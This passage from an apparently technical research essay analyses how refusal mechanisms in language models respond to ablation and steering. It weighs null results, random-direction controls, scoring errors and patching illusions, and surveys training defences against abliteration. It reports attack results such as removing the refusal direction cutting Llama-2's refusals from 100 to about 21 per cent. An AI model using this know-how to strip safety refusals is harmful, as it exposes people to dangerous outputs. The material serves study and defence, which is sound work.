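The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the core takes its partner's value. Suppose $a = 5$ and $a' = 3$, so the midpoint is $m = 4$. Setting the activation to zero then gives a dose of $\lambda = 8/(-2) = -4$. This ablation pushes the core well past its value for the opposite verdict, rather than just removing the information about truth. The edit that made OLMo-3 refuse more often may have had a similar problem.

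Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, supported or opposed the model's verdict at different doses. For a direction $r$, they fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is positive if the direction supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how that contribution changes with the core. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of them, which the researchers call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range.

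A counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -0.7$ contributes −0.7 in the intact model and 0 when the core is neutral, so the ablation raises its contribution by 0.7, as in the cancellation example. A true backup would stay at its resting level until the core's signal became weak enough, and then switch on. The straight lines are better explained by an opposition that was already present before the ablation. In GPT-2 small, on the naming task where researchers had first reported backups, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

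The law has not yet been tested on refusals. It is based mainly on true-or-false judgments at a single token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also claim the linear relationship only for doses between −1 and 1, because the responses level off beyond full reversal.

If the law holds for refusals, a surviving refusal will sometimes mean less hidden reliance than the word "repair" suggests. A true backup hides the refusal's reliance on the removed mechanism. But if a counterweight cancels 70 per cent of a mechanism's push, the mechanism's net contribution is only 30 per cent, and ablation measures that correctly. Removing the mechanism while holding the counterweight at its original value would lower the score by the full amount and so overstate the mechanism's net importance. Researchers could tell the two cases apart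 by reducing the refusal signal in steps and checking whether later components respond steadily, like a counterweight, or switch on suddenly, like a backup.

### A trace that restores the refusal

In a reasoning model, the reasoning text can also act as a backup. Suppose researchers weaken the refusal signal while the model reads the request, then let it reason without further interference. The model computes new activations for every token it writes. If it writes a sentence that mentions a relevant rule, that sentence can affect the activations for later tokens, and the refusal signal may return.

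A long trace gives the model many chances to raise a safety concern. Suppose each sentence has a 1 per cent chance of raising one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 sentences does so is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. If researchers remove the direction at every layer and token, the signal can't return along it, but the written concern can still influence the answer through other parts of the network.

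A model can raise a concern about a request and still comply. One of the edited reasoning models wrote that a request involved a crime and then answered it. Yang and colleagues' steered model complied in 70 per cent of cases when it had no reasoning trace. Its original trace made it refuse more often, but with the traces it wrote under steering, it complied in 94 per cent of cases.

Researchers could test whether the reasoning trace restores the refusal signal by removing the signal from the activations only at the prompt, then measuring it at each later token. If the signal returned after a particular sentence, they could resample the trace from just before that sentence and keep only the versions that did not raise the safety concern. If the model then stopped refusing, its refusal would have depended on the trace as a backup.

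### Training that withstands ablation

Developers can also make refusals harder to remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the safety signal in one direction. They trained three small chat models on longer refusals that each contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation.

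On 550 harmful questions, ablation reduced the refusal rate of the standard Llama-2 7B from 100 to 20.7 per cent. After the extended training, it reduced the rate only from 100 to 92.7 per cent. Two Qwen2.5 models with the extended training still had refusal rates of 91 and 97 per cent after ablation, compared with about 14 to 15 per cent for the standard versions.

Ablation also damaged the retrained models more. The share of coherent answers fell from 100 to 89.1 per cent for the retrained Llama-2 but did not fall for the standard version. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had spread across more of the network and become harder to separate from other abilities.

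The extended refusals may also have made the right direction harder to find. They open with a neutral overview, so the model no longer has to begin refusing at its first word. A direction estimated just before the reply might therefore miss a decision that forms several sentences later. Estimating directions at the tokens just before the explicit refusal would help distinguish this possibility from a real spread.

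Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used a more direct method. During training, they repeatedly removed the refusal direction while the model processed harmful requests, and rewarded it for refusing anyway. The model therefore had to learn other ways to recognise harm. They compared it with a model trained on the same refusals without the ablation:

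| Model | Harmful answers under ablation, original (%) | After ordinary refusal training (%) | After training with ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The middle column shows that extra refusal examples account for only part of the improvement. The training also reduced harmful answers from 29.9 to 11.5 per cent when an automated system reworded requests to get past Llama-3's safeguards. In published examples, ablation made the retrained Llama-3 open in a friendly tone, as if about to comply, but it still declined.

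Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why the wording of refusals matters. Training pushes the activations towards whatever the model should write first. If every refusal starts with the same token, the pushes are similar and the refusal signal becomes concentrated. Labunets measured concentration with the *stable rank*:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

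The values $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2, \ldots$ give the size of the signal along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. If they are 8, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.25, and most of the signal lies along one direction. If there are only two values and they are equal, the stable rank is 2.

Labunets trained copies of a small OLMo-2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy used between 1 and 16 different opening tokens for its refusals. The copies refused at similar rates before Labunets removed one direction. Those with more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals after the removal. Removing several directions together might have ended the remaining refusals, but the study did not test this.

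A defence can work by hiding the refusal direction. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edited a model's weights to replace the refusal signal with random substitutes, and adjusted the components that read it so that ordinary behaviour stayed much the same. This raised the refusal score after ablation by 14.70 points for Gemma-2 9B but only 2.16 for Llama-3 8B. The edited model still has an internal refusal mechanism, but the usual comparison of harmful and harmless requests is less likely to find it.

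Llama-2's refusals are more robust after extended training. When the mechanism is removed, the version with extended training keeps 93 per cent of its refusals, while the standard version keeps a fifth. Yet if surviving refusals were a sign of theatrical deliberation, as Abreu Filho first proposed, the version with extended training would fail the test and the standard version would pass.

### How much a null result says

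The weight of a null result depends on how often the test misses real reliance. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a researcher thinks it 50 per cent likely that a refusal relies on a safety mechanism. When it does, her ablation leaves the refusal in place 60 per cent of the time, because of backups or an incomplete edit. When it does not, the refusal survives 95 per cent of the time. After seeing the refusal survive, she should calculate

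$$P(\text{reliance} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.39$$

Her confidence falls only from 50 to 39 per cent. A second, independent null result would lower it to 29 per cent. But if both refusals survived because of the same backup, the second result would barely lower it further. Several failed ablations of the same kind are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones, as the conflicting results for GPT-OSS-20B illustrate.

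Before interpreting a null result, researchers should check that the edit worked. They can compute a new direction from the edited model's activations and see whether it still separates refused requests from answered ones. If it does, some of the signal remains, and they can remove the new direction too. They should also estimate the probability of refusal from many samples.

Mueller recommends intervening on sets of components and finding those sets step by step, because testing every combination would take too long. Ahmad and colleagues mention a method by Gong and colleagues that looks for components whose removal matters more once the main ones are gone. In a model that reasons before answering, the search should include the reasoning trace. Researchers also need to compare the results with those from removing random sets of the same size, since damage accumulates as more components are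 removed.

Mueller also advises testing for sufficiency by activating a component where it is normally inactive. In the toy model, this would show that route A exists, but not whether the model was using it. Testing more varied requests can also help. A harmful request that no written rule covers might activate only route A, in which case removing A would end the refusal.

If these extra tests cut the researcher's miss rate from 60 to 10 per cent and the other figures stayed the same, a null result would lower her confidence from 50 to about 10 per cent.

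## Why a refusal can vanish without showing reliance on a safety mechanism

The researcher in the last example thought it 50 per cent likely that a refusal relied on a safety mechanism. Her first ablation would end the refusal 40 per cent of the time if it did, and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. If the refusal disappears, she should therefore calculate

$$P(\text{reliance} \mid \text{refusal ends}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.89$$

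The result is persuasive only because refusals that do not rely on the mechanism so rarely disappear. If they disappeared 20 per cent of the time, confidence that the refusals rely on the mechanism would rise only to 67 per cent. An edit can end refusals that do not rely on the mechanism by breaking the model or removing some other ability. The scoring can also miss refusals that are still there, and some edits create an effect that is absent from the intact model.

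### Damage to the whole model

An edit can stop a model from refusing by making it write gibberish, as happened in some of the edited GPT-OSS-20B's outputs. Researchers can catch this by reading the answers and comparing their length and repetitiveness with those of the intact model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested edits of different strengths on Qwen3-8B's refusals of politically sensitive questions. The weakest edit left most refusals in place, a moderate one removed them all, and the strongest made the text less coherent. Researchers can therefore learn much about refusal only from edits of moderate strength.

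A damaged model can still produce coherent text. An edited model that can no longer identify a request as being about fraud may answer it as though it were about bookkeeping. General benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning detect large losses of ability. To check for this particular failure, researchers could also have the edited model summarise each request before answering it.

Removing random directions from a model, as a control, shows how much of a change comes from disturbance alone. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing up to five random directions from Qwen3 1.7B raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 22 to 45 per cent. Removing up to ten from the 8B and 14B versions did not change the refusal rate. A researcher who removed a suspected safety direction from the 1.7B model and saw compliance double might have found only that the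 model was fragile. The right test is whether removing the suspected direction has a larger effect than removing random ones.

However, removing a random direction can change the activations too little to be a fair control. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for $1/d$ of an activation's squared length, so removing one in OLMo-3, which has 4,096 dimensions, typically shifts an activation by about 1/64 of its length. The suspected direction may account for much more. If so, removing it would disturb the model more even if it had nothing to do with refusal. Researchers can correct for this by scaling the random edit until it changes the activations as much as removing the suspected direction does.

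Researchers also need to compare the suspected direction with enough random ones. With only five random directions, the suspected direction would have the largest effect one time in six even if it were no different from the others. Using 19 random directions reduces that chance to 5 per cent.

Directions with a known meaning make a harder test than random ones. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* used both kinds, including directions for sentiment and formality. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements, and the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests instead of 62. Five random directions changed nothing when removed, and a direction for the assistant's tone of voice changed one decision. At least one direction besides the refusal direction therefore affects OLMo-3's refusals, and the random controls alone would not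 have been enough to show this.

### Removing more than refusal

An edit can pass the random-direction control and still affect abilities besides refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examined models whose refusal direction had been edited out of their weights (abliteration), using decisions that gave the models nothing to refuse. The unedited versions refused none of their 10,800 decisions. In two model families, the edited versions were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words of uncertainty. Their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, so the side effects depend partly on the model.

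*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) inserted the direction for a concept into a model's activations and tested whether the model could detect it. Removing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models, by between 15 and 58 percentage points at best, after allowing for false alarms. Removing random directions of the same size mostly gave no improvement. Perhaps the models had partly learned to deny having such internal states, which would be a kind of refusal. Either way, the refusal direction does more than stop the model from answering harmful requests.

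The loss of moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B, mentioned earlier, bears more directly on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson gave the model 48 moral scenarios with a forced choice of answer, before and after removing its refusal direction:

| Edit | Harmful requests refused (%) | Moral questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 75.0 |
| Half strength | 90 | 66.7 |
| Full strength | 47.5 | 60.4 |

Random edits of matching size left accuracy at 74.7 per cent on average, and random edits twice that size left it at about 74. Removing the tone-of-voice direction had no effect either. The loss of accuracy is therefore specific to the refusal direction, and it grows with the strength of the edit.

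The contrast between Llama and the other models rests on small numbers. Llama lost four correct answers at half strength and seven at full strength, and the 95 per cent interval for the full drop runs from 6 to 25 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost three under the same edit, which Reblitz-Richardson counts as within the range of the random controls, while OLMo-3 gained two. Llama probably differs from the others, but testing more questions would give much firmer evidence.

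The edit was supposed to disable a safety mechanism, but it also impaired moral judgement. The lost refusals might therefore be a symptom of worse judgement, which would mean the test failed. But if Llama refuses by judging requests morally, any edit that disables its refusals should also impair its judgement, and the loss then shows how the model refuses. Patching, which removes nothing, supports this second interpretation because moral content transferred most of the effect on refusal in Llama, as described earlier.

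At half strength, accuracy fell before refusals did, so the loss of refusals cannot explain the drop in accuracy. This result doesn't show whether worse judgement caused the later loss of refusals. Most of the harmful requests were probably clear enough for the model to recognise even with somewhat worse judgement, whereas a small change could alter its answer to a close moral question.

The lower accuracy may not mean that Llama understands less. A probe could still read moral content perfectly from the edited model's activations, so the information was present, whether or not the model used it. The edit might also have made the model more likely to judge any action acceptable. Counting errors separately for acceptable and unacceptable actions would reveal such a bias.

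On balance, the loss seems to be evidence that Llama's refusals draw on moral content. If an ablation removes those refusals, it therefore shows that they relied on something that includes moral judgement, but not necessarily on a separate safety mechanism. In a reasoning model, an edit that impaired moral judgement could change both the trace and the refusal, whether or not one depends on the other.

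Researchers could run two further tests. First, they could ask the edited model, in a separate conversation, whether each request it now answers is harmful. If it still identifies the harm, the edit has cut the link between recognising harm and refusing. Second, they could subtract the moral content from the refusal direction and remove only the remainder, much as *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* subtracted components related to mathematics, coding and other abilities. If this ended refusals but left moral judgement intact, the two would be separable. If the model still refused, its refusals probably depended on the part that the moral and refusal directions share.

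### Refusals that the scoring misses

Sometimes the model still refuses, but the method used to detect refusals misses it. When Yang and colleagues compared detection methods with hand labels, phrase matching found only 9 of 25 refusals, while a guard model, trained to classify unsafe content, found 21.

Phrase matching made no mistakes on the compliant answers. All its errors were missed refusals, which made the model look less safe than it was. Suppose a model opens every refusal with a stock apology, and an edit makes it refuse in different words without changing any of its decisions. If phrase matching recognised the same share of the new refusals, the measured refusal rate would fall from 100 to 36 per cent.

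When the error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. If the scorer recognises a share $s$ of refusals and a share $c$ of compliant answers, a measured refusal rate $q$ implies a true rate of

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - c)}{s + c - 1}$$

The guard model had $s = 0.84$ and $c = 0.88$. When Yang and colleagues steered their model but kept the original trace, they measured a refusal rate of 61 per cent. The formula corrects this to $0.49/0.72$, or 68 per cent, which lowers compliance from 39 to 32 per cent. When the model also wrote a new trace, they measured a refusal rate of 6 per cent, which the formula turns into an impossible −8 per cent. Chance could explain this, because the 12 per cent error rate on compliant answers comes from only three mistakes in 25. The guard model may also make different errors on steered answers. Researchers should measure the error rates on answers from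 the edited model, using human raters who do not know which version wrote them.

An apparent drop in refusals can be mostly a change of style, as in the Gemma-2-9B experiment in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. When the researchers disabled features associated with questions about the model's own instructions, most refusals appeared to end as measured by phrase counting, but many had only turned into deflections. A language model acting as judge classified 90 per cent of the answers as still refusals or deflections. Average compliance rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval that includes zero. There were at most 20 prompts, so the other 10 per cent amounts to one or two answers.

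For harmful requests, disabling a different set of features had a clearer effect, raising compliance by 0.85 on the same scale (interval 0.30 to 1.50). But when the researchers disabled these features at a later layer, some refusals changed from statements of what the model could not provide into impersonal warnings about danger, many of which a search for first-person phrases would miss.

The same model still refused to discuss its instructions when the harmful-request direction was added, but its vocabulary changed. Safety-related words rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per hundred tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 for random directions. A random-direction control cannot expose this kind of scoring error, because the change of style is specific to the harmful-request direction. Researchers need to score what an answer discloses separately from how it declines.

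### Edits that create their own effect

An edit can also change behaviour through a route that the intact model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens in subspace patching, which copies the part of an activation along a direction $v$ from one run into another:

$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A \cdot v - h_B \cdot v)\,v$$

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between answered and refused requests, but no later part of the network uses it, so it is *disconnected*. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is zero for every ordinary request, but a large positive value would make the model comply. An answered request has $h_A = (2, 0)$, a refused one has $h_B = (-2, 0)$, and the vector $v$ is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

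The components of the two activations along $v$ are $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$, so patching adds $2\sqrt{2}\,v = (2, 2)$ to $h_B$ and gives $h_B' = (0, 2)$. The dormant coordinate is now 2 and the model complies. This makes it look as if $v$ carried the decision, although neither coordinate affected the decision in the intact model. Patching along either axis alone would not change the answer. Patching along the diagonal does, because it combines the first coordinate's correlation with refusal and the second's influence on the answer.

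Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They trained it inside an MLP that seemed to contribute little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 internal units but writes to a stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activity are disconnected. Patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent on average. After they took out the direction's disconnected part, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with reductions of 141 per cent before and 128 per cent after. (Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

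In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Activations naturally vary along directions that later parts of a network ignore, so even a correct direction can have a disconnected part. They demonstrate this with a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three units $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third unit evidently carries the signal. Patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the disconnected part of that unit's direction, patching raises the output to only 1.8, so the check would reject the correct answer.

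The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes the check, but so does the misleading direction, which combines the first two units. With the shortened lengths, the correct direction keeps only 20 per cent of its effect, compared with 40 per cent for the misleading one. Either way, the check cannot identify the correct direction in this network, so the objection stands. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes it look different, and they base their case about real models partly on the distinct roles of attention and MLPs.

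The reply also criticises the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction that reduced the preference by 47 per cent changed only 4 per cent of the model's answers. A fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent, even though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues argued in the original paper that several components usually share a task, so a modest contribution from one can matter. For refusals, though, an edit that changed only 4 per cent of decisions would be weak evidence that researchers had found the mechanism.

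Both papers are about patching, but the same geometric problem arises with removal. In the two-coordinate example, plain ablation along $v$ changes the refused request from $(-2, 0)$ to $(-1, 1)$, which activates the dormant coordinate at half the value that patching produced. Makelov and colleagues note that their reasoning also applies to this kind of subtraction, and they used a version of it to imitate edits to facts stored in GPT-2 XL. That version had almost no effect without the disconnected part.

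The result depends heavily on how researchers find the direction. Subtracting the two activations in the example gives $(4, 0)$, which has no dormant part because the second coordinate is zero for both requests. Removing that direction does nothing, which is the correct result. More generally, a difference of means cannot pick up a coordinate that stays constant across both sets of requests, but directions that researchers optimise for their effect on refusal can, and so can the weights of a probe.

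The protection applies only at the layer and token position where researchers took the averages, whereas the direction is removed everywhere. Arditi defended that choice in an online discussion, arguing that the model can then never represent the direction, so any change in behaviour must involve it. That is true, but the direction may play a different role at other layers. He also reported that removing it at a few middle layers worked about as well, and this narrower edit is less likely to have unrelated effects.

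Editing the residual stream is also safer than editing inside an MLP, because everything passing between layers at a given token goes through the stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-2's residual stream that all later attention heads ignore, and found none at the layer they studied. The usual ablation, which removes a difference-of-means direction from the residual stream, is therefore among the methods least exposed to the problem. Researchers can check for the problem directly by testing whether the edited model's later activations resemble those of ordinary answered requests or take values that no real request produces.

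### A necessary input is not the decision

Even if an edit passes all these checks, the direction may still be only an input to the decision. Suppose a model refuses only when a request contains an alarming word and other parts of the model also classify the request as harmful. Removing the word detector would end every refusal while leaving the text coherent and benchmark scores unchanged. The detector was therefore necessary for refusal, even though it only recognized words and did not assess harm.

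A comparison of harmful and harmless requests could easily find such a detector, because the requests differ in wording as well as harm. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers trained to locate a concept in a network are often accurate because they rely on features that accompany the concept but are not necessary for it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) traces a related error to the surrounding text. That text influences both the concept and the rest of the activation, so the two become correlated, and a measure of information can score the wrong subspace higher than the right one.

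Changing the words and the harm separately would expose the detector, because the imagined model answers a harmful request in ordinary words that don't trigger it. The model also answers a harmless question about killing a computer process, which makes it seem to understand the difference. Reblitz-Richardson's requests come close to this test, because their wording stays similar while their aims range from planning a household budget to laundering money. OLMo-3 refused a much smaller share of even the most harmful of these than of an ordinary set of harmful requests, whereas Llama-3.1 refused nine out of ten of those with harmful aims. This is what we would expect if OLMo-3 responded more to surface cues and Llama more to intent, though the samples were small.

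Researchers can also trace a refusal back to earlier activations. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* calculates which changes to early activations would most alter the later refusal signal, then looks for learned features that match those changes. If the matching features respond to particular words, the refusal direction may reflect little more than word choice. Features that respond to the same aim in different wordings would suggest that the model has some understanding of it.

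A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. Kompella and Mahajan found that Sarvam-30B represents harm in nearly the same direction in English and in Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the middle layers, yet it refuses harmful requests less reliably in the languages with less training data. The model must therefore use this recognition differently in different languages.

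In a reasoning model, a refusal can depend on a detector that doesn't itself decide whether to refuse. The tutoring model might have a detector for the word "essay" whose only effect is to make the trace mention the rule on graded work. The model then considers in the trace whether the rule applies and decides to decline. If the detector is removed, the rule never comes up and the model writes the essay.
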